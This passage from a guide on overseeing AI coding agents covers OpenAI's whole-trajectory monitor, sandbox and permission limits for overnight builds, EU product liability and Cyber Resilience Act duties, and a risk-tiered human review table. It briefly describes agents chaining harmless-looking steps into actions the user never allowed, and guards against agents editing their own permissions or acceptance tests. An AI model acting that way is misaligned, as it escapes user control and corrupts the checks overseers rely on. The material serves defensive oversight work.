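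Approving one action at a time is a weak defence against this, because each step can look harmless even when the steps together do something the user would never have allowed. OpenAI added a monitor that follows the whole sequence of actions, can pause the session, and alerts the user. It also gave users a better view of what the model was doing and trained the model to remember instructions during long runs.

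When OpenAI replayed a small set of earlier problem cases, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and the company judged the ones they missed to be minor. Because OpenAI was assessing its own system, this is better evidence that the problem exists than that the safeguards solve it.

For a build that runs overnight or longer, limits outside the model are safer than instructions alone:

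- The agent works in a container with a copy of the project, no real customer data and no passwords for live systems.
- It can reach only the network addresses that the build needs, or none at all.
- It can propose changes but can't publish a release, alter its own permissions or edit the acceptance tests.
- The harness enforces limits on spending and running time.
- A separate monitor reads the whole trajectory, and somebody is available to respond if it pauses the run.

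### Who is legally responsible in the European Union

Two EU laws adopted in 2024 make the manufacturer responsible, and neither exempts code that an agent wrote. A company that markets a program under its own name can be its manufacturer even if somebody else developed it for the company.

The revised Product Liability Directive, (EU) 2024/2853, treats software as a product. Even a manufacturer that was not negligent must compensate people if a defect injures them, damages their private property or destroys their personal files. The directive covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, through national laws that may differ in detail. A court can order a manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, and must presume the product was defective if the manufacturer refuses.

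The Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/2847, requires manufacturers to assess security risks, release products without known exploitable vulnerabilities and fix new ones during a support period. As adopted, its duty to report vulnerabilities that attackers are already exploiting applies from 11 September 2026, and most of its other duties apply from 11 December 2027. Both laws exempt free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity.

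Neither law requires a person to read each line of code. A company may rely on automated review, but it remains responsible for what the review misses. Legal responsibility is therefore a strong reason to assess risk carefully and keep good records, but a weaker reason to read all the code.

### A review procedure by risk

The amount of human review should depend on the harm that a failure could cause. No experiment has tested the following arrangement as a whole, but it applies the evidence above to three versions of confget:

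| | Personal tool | Shared tool | Public service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | Confget on its owner's laptop | Confget in a company's build scripts | A settings server that stores passwords |
| Who approves the specification and tests | The owner | The owner and someone who uses the tool | The owner and a security specialist |
| What a person reads | Installation steps and the list of dependencies | Also the public interface and any code that changes or deletes files | Also all code for logins, permissions, secrets, outside input and network requests |
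| Automated checks | Hidden tests | Also review by an agent that uses a different model | Also attack tests, several AI reviewers and a check for vulnerable dependencies |
| Who approves the release | The owner | A named maintainer | A named manager, after a limited trial |

People should approve the specification and tests before the build starts. For the public service, the specification needs to state who may read and change each setting, what must never appear in a response, and which addresses the server may contact. Each rule should have at least one test that tries to break it. A person should also approve every change to the agents' instruction files, because AI reviewers do badly on them.

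Reading only the sensitive code saves a lot of time if that code is in one place. Suppose the settings server has 12,000 lines, of which 900 handle logins, permissions and outside input. At 300 lines an hour, a person needs 40 hours to read the whole program but only three to read those parts. If permission checks are scattered through every file, the person has to read every file. The specification can prevent this by requiring every permission decision to go through one module. Because agents' code tends to deteriorate as they extend it, an automatic check should enforce the rule after each change.

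Before relying on its AI reviewers, the team should plant known defects and count how many the reviewers catch. It should also have a person read a random sample of the changes that would normally go through without human review. If 5% of those changes needed a person's attention, a sample of 60 has about a 95% chance of including at least one of them.

The record for each release should contain the specification, the test results, the trajectories, any pauses by the monitor, and the names of the people who approved each part. Each approval should refer to one exact commit. If an agent changes the permission code after the security specialist has read it, the release should wait until someone has read the change.
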